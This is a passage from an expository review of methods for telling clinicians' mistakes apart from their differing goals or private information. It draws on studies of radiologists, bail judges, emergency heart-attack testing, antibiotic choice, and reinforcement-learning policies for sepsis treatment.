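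Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more, and the pattern was even stronger in the 44 groups with the best balance. This is strong evidence that skill differs, because if radiologists differed only in their preferences, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. The differences were also large. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for miss rate to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

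To estimate how much of the variation came from skill, the researchers fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy sign of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the sign exceeds a threshold. Skill, the correlation between the sign and the true condition, ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Preference is how much worse a radiologist considers a miss than an unnecessary diagnosis, and the average radiologist treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad. In the model, variation in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

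Missing pneumonia is much worse than diagnosing it wrongly, so a radiologist who finds X-rays hard to read is right to diagnose more patients. A researcher who assumed that all radiologists were equally skilled would attribute the extra diagnoses to an unusually strong fear of missing pneumonia.

These percentages depend on more assumptions than does the finding that skill differs. Even this model estimates preferences by assuming that radiologists know how skilled they are and set the best threshold for those preferences. If a radiologist overestimates her own skill and therefore diagnoses too few patients, the model's estimate of how much she minds misses will be too low.

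This method would be harder to apply to sepsis. Everyone agrees that radiologists should find pneumonia, and a missed case often becomes apparent within days, but no later event shows which patients should have received a vasopressor. If a rota gave two intensive care doctors similar patients, and one gave fewer vasopressors and had more deaths, she might be less skilled or she might put more weight on comfort. Random assignment would at least rule out the possibility that her patients were sicker or more often wanted to refuse treatment. But comparing doctors wouldn't reveal a goal or a mistake that they all share.

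### Information that never reached the data

A doctor can also look wrong because the researcher lacks information the doctor had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, and 25% of patients have low blood pressure, but the data don't include blood pressure. A researcher using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

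Whether one accepts this depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors, and look for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the doctors' actions look optimal. They try only to measure how much information must be missing, not to recover it.

Each patient n gets a set of adjustments, zₙ. The method looks for the smallest total adjustment, over all patients, that brings the mismatch between the doctors' actions and the optimal ones below a chosen limit. The adjustments enter through the reward:

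reward for patient n = shared reward(x, a) + sum over k of [closeness of x to μₖ × zₙ(k, a)]

Here x is the patient's recorded condition, a is the action, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are reference points among the recorded conditions. An adjustment can make one treatment more attractive for one patient when her condition is close to a reference point. If all the adjustments are zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

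The algorithm has two phases.

1. It sets all adjustments to zero and infers the shared reward that best explains the decisions.
2. It freezes that reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. It also keeps the action values for a patient without adjustments close to those from phase 1, so that any further improvement has to come from the adjustments.

In the two-treatment example, phase 1 would show that B is usually better. Phase 2 would then add an adjustment in favour of A for the patients who received A.

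Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation tasks in which they controlled what was hidden. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined the right route, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two decisions, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts. The measure therefore followed the amount of hidden information fairly closely.

They then hid variables in a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour, and in MIMIC-IV data from 1,684 intensive care admissions with low blood pressure. In the hospital data, doctors chose each hour between no treatment, a vasopressor, fluid, or both.

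| Information available | Decisions matched in phase 1 | Decisions matched in phase 2 | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: all but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulator: time and two tumour measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Simulator: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Hospital: all clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Hospital: time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
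| Hospital: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Within each data set, the adjustments grew when the researchers hid useful variables and hardly changed when the extra variables were uninformative, which is a good sign that the measure works as intended. The sizes of the adjustments can't be compared between the simulator and the hospital, because the hospital analysis used more reference points and more actions.

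The phase 2 match rates are less impressive than they look, because the method fits the adjustments for each hospital stay to that stay's own treatments. With 30 reference points and four actions, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers for about 59 decisions on average, although the penalty pushes many of these numbers towards zero. Benac and colleagues point out that 90% is well above the 50 to 60% that earlier methods reached on the same task, but the 90% measures how well the method can explain decisions it has already seen, and nobody would know a new patient's adjustments in advance.

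The method also can't test whether the doctors were right, because it assumes they were. Suppose blood pressure made no difference in the example, and doctors gave a quarter of patients treatment A by mistake. The recorded decisions and the adjustments could be identical, and a researcher would then wrongly attribute the doctors' mistakes to information missing from the records.

As with Bovenzi and colleagues' method, a mistake that every doctor makes might not show up, because phase 1 would build it into the shared reward. The adjustments mostly measure how inconsistently doctors treated patients who look alike in the data. A small adjustment therefore doesn't show that the doctors' decisions were good, but a large one is a useful warning that the data may lack information the doctors used, which would make off-policy evaluation unreliable.

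### A missing measurement or a missing goal?

Inconsistent treatment can also come from goals that differ between patients. Suppose two patients have the same low blood pressure, and only one receives a vasopressor. The other may have a heart problem that makes the drug dangerous, or she may have asked for comfort care. If neither fact is in the data, the method would make the same adjustment whichever reason applies, increasing her reward for no treatment. Benac and colleagues attribute the adjustments to missing observations, but each one changes the reward for a single patient, so it could just as well reflect a different goal.

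Other treatments may help distinguish the two. A heart problem is a reason to avoid some drugs, but doctors would probably continue antibiotics, fluids or dialysis. A patient under comfort care would usually stop receiving several of these at about the same time. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a doctor who has seen signs that a patient is certain to die may stop the same treatments.

If doctors get similar patients by chance, outcomes can help explain why their decisions differ. Suppose one doctor gives vasopressors to 40 of every 100 patients and another gives them to 30. If the second doctor withholds the drug from the extra ten because she has noticed it would endanger their lives, her patients should survive at least as often as the first doctor's. If she withholds it because she puts more weight on comfort, more of them may die. But more may also die if she is wrong about the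 drug. Survival can therefore help to distinguish better information from a different goal, but not a different goal from a mistake.

The most direct test is to add the missing facts for some patients and fit the model again. The hospital analysis did not include treatment limitations, although many hospitals record them with a time. If adding them shrank the adjustments mainly for patients with comfort orders, that would suggest that differing goals explained part of the inconsistency. If adding bedside findings from the notes shrank the adjustments more, missing measurements would be the better explanation. Some cases would remain ambiguous, because doctors often write a comfort order after noticing something at the bedside that convinces them the patient can't recover.

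## Can clinicians be shown to be mistaken when their goal is unknown?

A researcher who doesn't know a doctor's goal may still be able to show that no plausible goal explains the doctor's decisions. Economists have developed this idea furthest in studies of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Court records, like hospital records, contain the decisions and some of the outcomes, but not the decision-makers' goals.

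### Beating the judges on one outcome

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with those of an algorithm that predicted what defendants would do if released. In their simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

But the judges may have had other goals too. Suppose a judge releases a mother of three who has a 30% risk of missing her court date, and detains a man with a 20% risk who has threatened a witness. An algorithm that considers only missed court dates would do the opposite. It would score better than the judge on that measure, but the children would be separated from their mother and the witness would be in danger. A comparison that favours the algorithm because it omits payoffs like these has *omitted payoff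 bias*.

Kleinberg and co-authors tried to rule it out by checking other outcomes that judges might care about. The algorithm's gains held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and it could achieve them while also reducing racial disparities. The official goal was also unusually narrow. Rambachan notes that judges in New York are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, though they may also care about things they are supposed to ignore. The checks rule out several explanations, but nobody can check a payoff that the court didn't record, such as the effect on the mother's children.

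Rambachan also points out that comparing an algorithm with the pooled decisions of all judges requires assuming that the judges have the same preferences and the same kind of private information, and that their preferences don't depend on the defendant.

### Could any preferences explain the decisions?

Rambachan's test examines one judge at a time. It checks whether any preferences in a stated class, combined with any private information about the defendants' risk, could justify the judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

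In the main version, a judge can make two kinds of error, releasing someone who then fails to appear or detaining someone who would have appeared. The judge may consider either error worse, by any amount. A judge who considers them equally bad should release anyone whose risk of failing to appear is below 50%, and one who thinks a failure to appear is four times as bad should release anyone whose risk is below 20%. Whatever the preferences, a competent judge releases people below some risk threshold and detains people above it.

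In an invented example, a strict judge sees 100 defendants who have missed court dates before and 100 who haven't. She releases 50 of the first group, and 15 of them (30%) fail to appear. She releases 60 of the second group and detains 40. We don't know how many of those 40 would have failed to appear, but if courts assign cases by chance, a more lenient judge's decisions can set an upper limit:

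1. The lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants with no missed dates, releases 95 and detains 5. Of the 95, 6 fail to appear.
2. Even if all 5 detained defendants would have failed to appear, the total would be 11 in 100.
3. The strict judge's 100 defendants should therefore also include at most 11 who would fail to appear. She released 3 of these, so at most 8 of the 40 she detained (20%) would have failed.

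The strict judge released people whose average risk was 30%, so her threshold must be at least 30%. She also detained people whose average risk was at most 20%, so her threshold can't be above 20%. No threshold satisfies both conditions. Private information doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the 30% is the failure rate among the people she released after using everything she knew.

The general condition is

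highest failure rate among released defendants in any group ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate among detained defendants in any group,

where the comparison includes only defendants who are alike in every characteristic that may affect the judge's preferences.

The result therefore depends on which characteristics the researcher puts on that list. If the judge may care about missed court dates for their own sake, she can have one threshold for people who have missed a date and another for people who haven't, and the contradiction disappears. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic may affect preferences, the test can detect mistakes only if the data show that the judge had no useful private information. The test also requires some source of variation in leniency, or another way to limit the unknown failure rates. Otherwise all 40 detained defendants might have failed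 to appear, and the judge might have known it.

The phrase "any private information" also covers less than it seems to, because in the model such information can change the judge's estimate of a defendant's risk but not how much the judge cares about releasing that defendant. If the strict judge detained many low-risk people because they had threatened witnesses, and the records didn't mention the threats, the test would wrongly find a prediction mistake. So omitted payoff bias remains possible. Rambachan therefore describes the test as one of the joint hypothesis that the judge predicts accurately and has preferences of the assumed form.

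### The judges who failed the test

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. The defendants' characteristics formed 134,062 combinations with about four cases each, too few to compare. Rambachan therefore trained an algorithm on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. The test compared released defendants from the riskier half with detained defendants from the safer half.

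| Characteristics that may affect preferences | Judges who failed the test | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Rambachan claims that at least 20% of the judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This figure comes from the 5 of 25 in the third row. It doesn't show that the other judges predict well, because a judge can make many mistakes without producing a contradiction. The results were similar when a new arrest also counted as a bad outcome, a change that accounts for one of the more obvious omitted payoffs.

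The judges who failed the test reacted too little to the difference between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Rambachan estimates that letting an algorithm decide only these extreme cases would do at least as well as the judges, and could improve a combined score for missed court dates and detention by up to 20% in the worst case the data allow. Letting the algorithm make all of these judges' decisions could improve or worsen the score, depending on how much weight each outcome gets. So even when a judge has been shown to be mistaken, somebody has to choose a goal before concluding that an algorithm should take over.

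### What would the test need in a hospital?

Rambachan gives medical testing as another possible application. A doctor decides whether to test a patient for a heart attack, and the researcher sees a result only if the doctor orders the test. The test doesn't change whether the patient has had a heart attack, just as a bail decision doesn't change whether the defendant would appear if released. If a rota assigns patients to doctors more or less by chance, the results from doctors who test more can be used to set the limits for those who test less.

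Mistakes in vasopressor treatment are harder to show because the treatment changes the outcome. Judging a decision requires knowing how much the drug would improve the patient's chance of survival, but the records show each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, never both. Rambachan extends the framework to treatment choices in an appendix, but the limits would probably be wider in practice. A doctor who gives more vasopressor may also use fluids or antibiotics differently, so it would be hard to attribute a difference in survival to one drug.

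The researcher would also have to list the characteristics that may affect a doctor's preferences. Medical studies usually assume that doctors have the same preferences for all patients, as the study of radiologists described earlier does. This is reasonable for finding pneumonia but would be a poor assumption in intensive care, where age, frailty and an order limiting treatment can change what a doctor is trying to do. If these characteristics are on the list, the researcher can still compare patients who differ only in, say, lactate or kidney function. A doctor would then look mistaken if they consistently gave the drug to patients who gained less from it and withheld it from similar patients who gained more.

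Patients' unrecorded wishes would still be a problem. If a doctor withheld vasopressors because the patient had refused them, and the refusal wasn't recorded, the test would count that decision as evidence of bad predictions.

The sample would also have to be large. The 25 judges heard an average of about 9,700 cases each. The AI Clinician's developers used 17,083 admissions from a whole hospital, which is fewer than the roughly 19,400 cases that two of these judges heard on average.

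### Testing for heart attacks

The strongest medical evidence of mistakes comes from emergency departments. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined whether doctors tested the right patients for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack, using data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015.

The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries and injects dye to make a blockage visible on an X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Randomised trials have shown that treating a blockage promptly reduces deaths. But catheterisation is expensive and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke, so testing everyone would be a mistake.

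Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm on two thirds of the data to predict the result of a test from information available at the time of the decision. They used the other third to find groups of patients for whom doctors' decisions did not match the predicted risk, and checked what had happened to those patients.

They found errors of both over-testing and under-testing. Testing looked reasonable on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Many high-risk patients also went untested. Over the next 30 days, these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the threshold at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of those events led to death.

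A preference for more or less testing doesn't explain why doctors test low-risk patients while leaving high-risk patients untested. Doctors may want to test more than is good for patients, for example because hospitals earn money from tests. That would lower their threshold, so they would test some low-risk patients, but they would still test the high-risk ones. A strong dislike of invasive tests would raise the threshold, so they would leave some high-risk patients untested, but they would not test the low-risk ones. Making both errors together is the same kind of contradiction as in Rambachan's test.

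### Did the doctors know something?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer show there is a serious possibility that the doctors had good reasons the algorithm couldn't detect. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, were available for only some patients, so the main algorithm didn't use them. When the researchers added them for those patients, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for all of the highest-risk patients who had gone untested. An evaluation based on the original predictions would therefore have exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

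This is why the researchers relied on what later happened to the untested patients. If doctors had correctly recognised that these patients were safe, few would have had heart problems, but many did.

Another possible reason is that a patient was too frail for invasive treatment, in which case a test would have had little point. The researchers' main results cover only patients with no such reason against treatment. They also found that many of the high-risk untested patients didn't even get an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and routine whenever doctors suspect a heart problem. A doctor who suspected a blockage but thought the patient too frail for surgery would probably still have ordered one. The more likely explanation is that the doctors overlooked the risk. (A patient who wanted no investigation at all might also lack an ECG, but such patients are presumably less common in an emergency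 department than in intensive care.)

The most convincing evidence comes from a natural experiment. Some shifts test more patients than others, and which staff a patient sees depends on when they arrive. The researchers compared patients who came at the same hour on the same day of the week but saw different shifts. Recorded characteristics were largely balanced between the groups.

Across all patients, arriving during a shift when doctors tested more had no clear effect on health. But among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing had 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower mortality over the next year. If doctors on the other shifts had left the right patients untested, more testing shouldn't have saved lives. However, doctors on shifts with more testing may also be more attentive in other ways, which could explain part of the reduction.

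The lower rate of testing could still be justified if doctors thought sparing patients the tests was worth those extra deaths. Some patients would agree, but it's hard to believe that emergency doctors generally want this for people who may be having a heart attack. The researchers also describe how the mistakes might arise. The statistical model that best predicted the doctors' decisions was simpler than the one that best predicted the test results, and doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

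The size of the problem is much less certain than its existence. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number who were tested, depending on the policy they simulated.

Misreading a mistake as a goal can lead to a harmful remedy. If a hospital believed that its doctors overtested only for the money, it might reward them for testing less. Shifts that tested less avoided some useless tests, but they also missed more of the patients who needed testing.

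### Winning on every recorded outcome

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst et al., 2020) studies antibiotics for urinary tract infections. Doctors have to choose an antibiotic immediately, but a laboratory can grow the bacteria and test them against several drugs over the next few days. The records therefore show whether each drug would have worked, including the drugs the doctor didn't choose, so researchers don't need off-policy evaluation.

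The researchers considered two goals. One was to choose a drug that works, and the other was to avoid broad-spectrum antibiotics. These kill a wider range of bacteria, so they are more likely to work, but overuse makes resistance more common in the population. With Y equal to 1 if the drug works and C equal to 1 if it is broad-spectrum, the reward is

r = ωY + (1 − ω)(1 − C),

where ω is the weight on effectiveness. The researchers didn't try to find out which weight doctors used. Instead they learned a set of policies for different weights, so that a user could choose among them.

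They tried three methods. The simplest predicts which drugs will work and picks a narrow-spectrum one if possible. Another predicts the probability that each drug will work and picks the one with the highest expected reward. The last learns a rule for choosing the drug without first predicting the outcomes. All three produced policies that did better than the doctors on both goals.

An invented example shows why this is stronger than doing better on one outcome. Suppose doctors choose an effective drug for 88% of patients and a broad-spectrum one for 35%.

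| | Effective drug | Broad-spectrum drug | Lead over doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 88% | 35% | – |
| Policy A | 92% | 45% | 0.04ω − 0.10(1 − ω) |
| Policy B | 90% | 30% | 0.02ω + 0.05(1 − ω) |

Policy A is better than the doctors' decisions only if the weight ω is above 0.71, so a doctor who worries about resistance could reasonably reject it. Policy B is better than the doctors' decisions at every ω from 0 to 1, whatever weight the doctors used.

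An unrecorded outcome can still reverse the result. Suppose Policy B causes severe side effects in 3 more patients per 100 than the doctors' choices do, perhaps because doctors know about allergies that aren't in the data. If an ineffective drug counts as a loss of 1 and each use of a broad-spectrum drug as a loss of 0.5, then for every 100 patients Policy B gains 2 points from effectiveness and 2.5 from avoiding broad-spectrum drugs. It is worse overall if a severe side effect is more than 1.5 times as bad as an ineffective drug, and many doctors would probably agree that it is.

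The averages can also mislead even when every outcome is in the data, because a failure may matter more in some patients than in others. Suppose the doctors' choices fail in 10 of 100 patients, and delayed treatment endangers none of those 10. The policy's choices fail in 8, but 4 of those are pregnant women, in whom an untreated infection is more dangerous. The doctors did better if a failure in a pregnant woman is more than 1.5 times as bad as one in another patient. Giving failures the same weight in every patient would miss this, so the researcher should also check that the policy does better than the doctors within each group for which the harm of a failure differs.

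A learned policy's better performance on both recorded goals is therefore good evidence that doctors could have chosen better, especially since the records show directly which drugs would have worked. It doesn't prove that they were wrong, because the laboratory result isn't the same as the patient's recovery and doctors may have had goals beyond these two. Sepsis researchers can't easily copy this design, because they have no equivalent laboratory test for doses of fluid and vasopressor.

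Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, distinguish predictions about what will happen under each treatment from preferences, which are how much a patient values each result. An algorithm may be much better than a doctor at predicting which antibiotic will work but still be unable to determine whether a patient would accept a higher risk of side effects. They expect AI to be least suited to decisions for which patients' preferences vary a lot. Preferences surely vary this much for many decisions about life support.

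### Should an algorithm learn from doctors where they agree?

Boominathan and colleagues could also have their policy defer to the doctor in cases that doctors usually handle well. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* goes further by using experts' decisions to fill in missing goals. It proposes that an algorithm learn from these decisions where they are consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere.

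Usually only one expert decides each case, so the researchers have to estimate whether others would have agreed. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and look for cases in which its prediction is confident. Then they calculate how much each expert's past decisions influenced that prediction. If many experts influenced it, the researchers treat the case as one on which experts agree, and train the final algorithm on the experts' decision. If only one or two did, they train it on the recorded outcome instead.

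They tested the method on calls to a child abuse hotline. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and existing algorithms help them by predicting whether a child will end up in foster care. But a child can be in danger even if a social worker can help the family without removing the child. The researchers found that staff consistently treated some cases as high-risk even though the foster care prediction didn't reflect the danger. Their method was significantly more precise for these cases.

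*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of doctors who predict whether a comatose patient will recover before deciding whether to continue life support. Suppose doctors always withdraw it from patients with a certain pattern of brain damage. An algorithm trained on outcomes alone can't learn what would have happened to these patients if treatment had continued, because the records contain no such cases. The doctors' agreement may reflect sound knowledge that these patients don't recover, or a shared view that few patients would want the only kind of recovery possible.

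The doctors' agreement may also reflect a shared error. If some of these patients could have recovered, the records would not show it, because all of them died after doctors withdrew life support. The deaths would even seem to confirm the doctors' prediction. An algorithm that learns from the agreement would repeat the error, and every doctor in the data would appear to support it.

The hotline researchers acknowledge that their method assumes consistent decisions are correct, and that this can't be checked from the data alone unless experts care only about the recorded outcome. They suggest comparing the consistent decisions across demographic groups, which might reveal a shared bias but would miss a mistake that affects all groups equally. The heart attack study gives a reason to worry about consistent mistakes. If most doctors overlook blockages in patients without chest pain, they will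 consistently leave those patients untested, and the algorithm would learn to do the same.

Agreement can also come from habit. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that an algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns what they decide in the moment, but we want their considered judgment. Similarly, every doctor on a ward might order the same dose of fluid because it's the usual dose, though many might choose differently if asked to think about the individual patient.

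Comparing doctors can't settle cases in which they all made the same decision. Where every doctor withholds a treatment, a randomised trial could show what it does, if it were safe enough to try. If they withhold it because patients don't want it, a trial of its effect on survival wouldn't show that the doctors are wrong, and asking the patients would be more useful.

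## How should a learned policy be compared with observed practice?

To compare a learned policy with the doctors in the records, a researcher has to score both on the same goal, and people disagree about whose goal that should be. Some would use a hard outcome such as survival. Others would use the goal that doctors' decisions imply, or the weight the patient gives to each outcome. Still others would show results for a range of goals instead of picking one.

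### Whose goal should count?

Judging a policy by survival avoids relying on doctors' habits, which may be wrong. The emergency doctors who left high-risk patients untested were following ordinary practice, so a scale derived from ordinary practice could have hidden their mistake. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more practical reason, that survival is a clear goal and easy to measure. Using survival also leaves researchers less room to adjust the scoring until the policy beats observed practice.

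The argument for using the goal implied by practice is that doctors know things the records omit. Suppose nearly every doctor withholds vasopressors from patients in a certain clinical state, although the data suggest that the drugs would keep a few more of them alive. The doctors may all be wrong, or they may be acting on conversations with families that were never recorded.

Neither argument gives much weight to the patient's wishes, although she lives with the result. If she would refuse a month on a ventilator for a 5% chance of survival, a policy that puts her on one has not treated her well, even if most doctors would do the same. Where a patient has stated her wishes, they seem to be the right standard for her treatment. But a retrospective comparison covers thousands of patients whose wishes are missing from the data and can no longer be collected.

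### Scoring doctors on a goal inferred from their own decisions

Using the goal implied by practice is also circular. In the earlier example of patients with low blood pressure, each four-hour step with low pressure carries a penalty of 1 and each step on a vasopressor carries a penalty of c. The patients averaged 0.525 steps with low pressure and 0.84 steps on the drug, so the value of the doctors' policy is −0.525 − 0.84c.

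| Dislike of the drug (c) | Doctors' value | Best possible value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.69 | −0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | −1.03 | −0.94 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | −1.37 | −1.19 | 0.18 |

Inverse reinforcement learning picked 0.6 because it fits the doctors' decisions best. Of the three values, it also makes the doctors look best. Suppose they really had a c of 0.2 but underestimated the drug's effect. Their true shortfall would be 0.21, but a comparison based on the inferred reward would put it at 0.09, hiding more than half of their mistake.

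The method favors the doctors by design, because it looks for a reward under which their decisions are close to optimal. A learned policy can still score higher, since the best policy for any reward scores at least as well as the doctors do. But a small lead on such a reward is almost guaranteed, and it mostly measures how inconsistent the doctors were.

Some rewards are only partly inferred from doctors' decisions, such as the one Yu and Huang used in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. The doctors did not get the highest score there, but it is hard to know how much of their score is due to the inferred part of the reward.

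### Showing the result for every weight

A researcher who doesn't want to choose c can find the best policy for every value of it. This takes less work than it sounds, because the value of any fixed policy is a straight line in c. An algorithm can work backwards from the last step as usual, but store each action value as a formula in c instead of a number. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy published a method for several reward functions at once in 2012. In the blood pressure example, only three policies are ever the best:

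| Policy while pressure is low | Steps on the drug | Steps with low pressure | Best if c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug in both steps | 1.2 | 0.24 | below 0.5 |
| Drug in the first step only | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.5 to 0.85 |
| No drug | 0 | 1.19 | above 0.85 |
| Observed practice | 0.84 | 0.525 | – |

The policy that gives the drug only in the first step uses more of it than the doctors did, so it isn't better on both outcomes, as the antibiotic policies were. But it has a higher value than the doctors' decisions whenever c is below about 1.16. Anyone who prefers the doctors' decisions has to believe that four hours on a vasopressor are at least about 16% worse than four hours of low blood pressure. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, which they couldn't do from a single score.

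The range covers only goals that can be expressed as a value of c. In one version of this example, 20 of the 100 patients were under comfort care. A policy with the drug in the first step would give all 20 a vasopressor, and the table does not show that this would be wrong.

### Sets of acceptable treatments

A policy can also avoid relying on a single goal by recommending several treatments and letting the doctor or patient choose. Laber and colleagues did this for competing outcomes in 2014, and Tang and colleagues do it for treatments that lead to nearly the same survival. They reason that many treatments look almost equivalent when the reward is for survival, but may differ in side effects, cost or invasiveness.

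The obvious method is to accept every treatment whose action value is within, say, 5% of the best. That doesn't work for a long course, because an action value assumes that all later decisions will be the best ones. If the doctor gives up 5% at each of 14 steps, less than half of the original value may remain (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49). Tang and colleagues therefore calculate the value of a set by assuming that the doctor always picks its worst member:

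V(s) = lowest Q(s, a) among the treatments in the set for state s

The action values Q follow from V by the same equation as before.

The sets are acceptable if, in every state s, V(s) is at least (1 − ζ) times the best possible value. The margin ζ is the largest share of the best value one is willing to give up to allow a choice.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 20,940 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, with a reward of ±100 for survival in hospital. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. The estimated value was 91.6 for the single best policy, 84.3 for the sets and 73.1 for the doctors. (A second estimator gave 92.2 for the best policy and 89.7 for the sets.)

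With this comparison, a doctor who chooses a smaller dose to spare the patient side effects no longer counts as wrong if the dose is in the set. But the set still depends on survival, and someone has to choose the margin. A decision that lowers the value by more than 5% will fall outside the set, even if the patient strongly preferred it.

Sicker patients also had fewer options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the choice of treatment matters more for sicker patients. Part of the reason may also be that the algorithm returns only the single best action when the best possible value is negative, as it is for patients who will probably die, because a percentage margin makes no sense there. The method may thus offer the least choice to the patients who are most likely to have a goal other than survival.

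One exception was that very high doses of fluid and vasopressor sometimes appeared equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues think some patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. If they are right, survival is no basis for choosing between the two, and the choice should depend on what the patient wants. However, the data may also have mixed patients who were past saving with patients whose doctors had good reason to give them neither.

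### How many patients support the comparison?

Whichever goal a researcher picks, the effective sample may be small. Gottesman and colleagues describe a case where a few dozen of 3,855 patients were left. As a rough calculation, suppose a course of treatment has 14 decisions and agreement on each is independent of the others. If the policy and the doctors agree 90% of the time, about 880 of the 3,855 patients receive the treatment the policy recommends at every decision. At 80% agreement, about 170 do, and at 70%, about 26.

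Gottesman and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, and less reliable for discovering new treatments. A policy that is predicted to improve outcomes greatly by treating patients very differently from existing practice will usually have the least data to support it.

Readers need to check how a study counts its effective sample. Tang and colleagues report 2,801 out of 4,189 test patients, but they count every patient whose record was usable, however little weight it had. Their figure is therefore not necessarily better than an effective sample size of a few dozen calculated from the weights. In the three-patient example at the beginning, all three records were usable, but the effective sample size was 1.5.

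### Do different doses lead to different outcomes?

Even a large sample can't show which dose is better if the doses that doctors give make little measurable difference. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, examined this in 33,779 intensive care patients. They trained models to predict how three measures of severity, including the SOFA score, would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the doses of fluid and vasopressor that doctors gave during that time, and others didn't.

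Models with and without the doses had very similar errors. The error also stayed almost the same when Park and colleagues gave a trained model zero doses, or doses shuffled between patients. They then tried to predict the doses and mostly did badly, so doctors evidently do vary in their dosing. The researchers conclude that this variation isn't enough to cause measurable differences in outcomes.

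If that is right, an evaluation that credits a policy with preventing most deaths by changing these doses is very hard to believe. But there are other explanations. If sicker patients get more of a helpful drug, the benefit and the extra risk may cancel out in the data. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the doses. This seems quite possible, because the SOFA score includes points for vasopressors, so future doses should have helped to predict it even if the drug did nothing for the patient. The doses could also affect survival without changing severity over 18 hours.

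### Measurements that come after the treatment

The way researchers divide time can also distort a comparison. Each row of the AI Clinician's data combines the measurements and doses from the same four hours. Suppose the 70-year-old woman has a blood pressure of 50 mmHg from midnight, gets a vasopressor at 1 a.m., and stays at 50 until 1:30, when her pressure rises to 75 and remains there. Her average pressure from midnight to 4 a.m. is 66. The doctor acted on a pressure of 50, but in the data the doctor appears to have given the drug at 66, which is above the recommended minimum.

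Inverse reinforcement learning may then infer that doctors aim for a pressure well above 65. A policy that relied on the average also couldn't be used at the bedside, because the dose has to be chosen before the later readings exist.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) avoids this by pairing the measurements from one time step with the treatment in the next. Tang's earlier study of treatment sets used the AI Clinician's data and preprocessing, so it presumably has the same problem.

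When the steps are long, the correction can hide the reason for a dose. Measurements from midnight to 4 a.m. are now paired with doses from 4 to 8 a.m. If the woman's blood pressure collapses at 6:30 and her doctor responds at 7, the state doesn't include the collapse, and the doctor seems to have acted without a reason. Shorter steps reduce this delay, but they also increase the number of decisions per patient, which shrinks the effective sample size.

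Most of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used four-hour time steps. When they compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, policies learned with one- or two-hour steps did best overall, although the pattern depended on the learning method. They had to convert actions between step sizes so that all the policies could be evaluated on effectively the same test.

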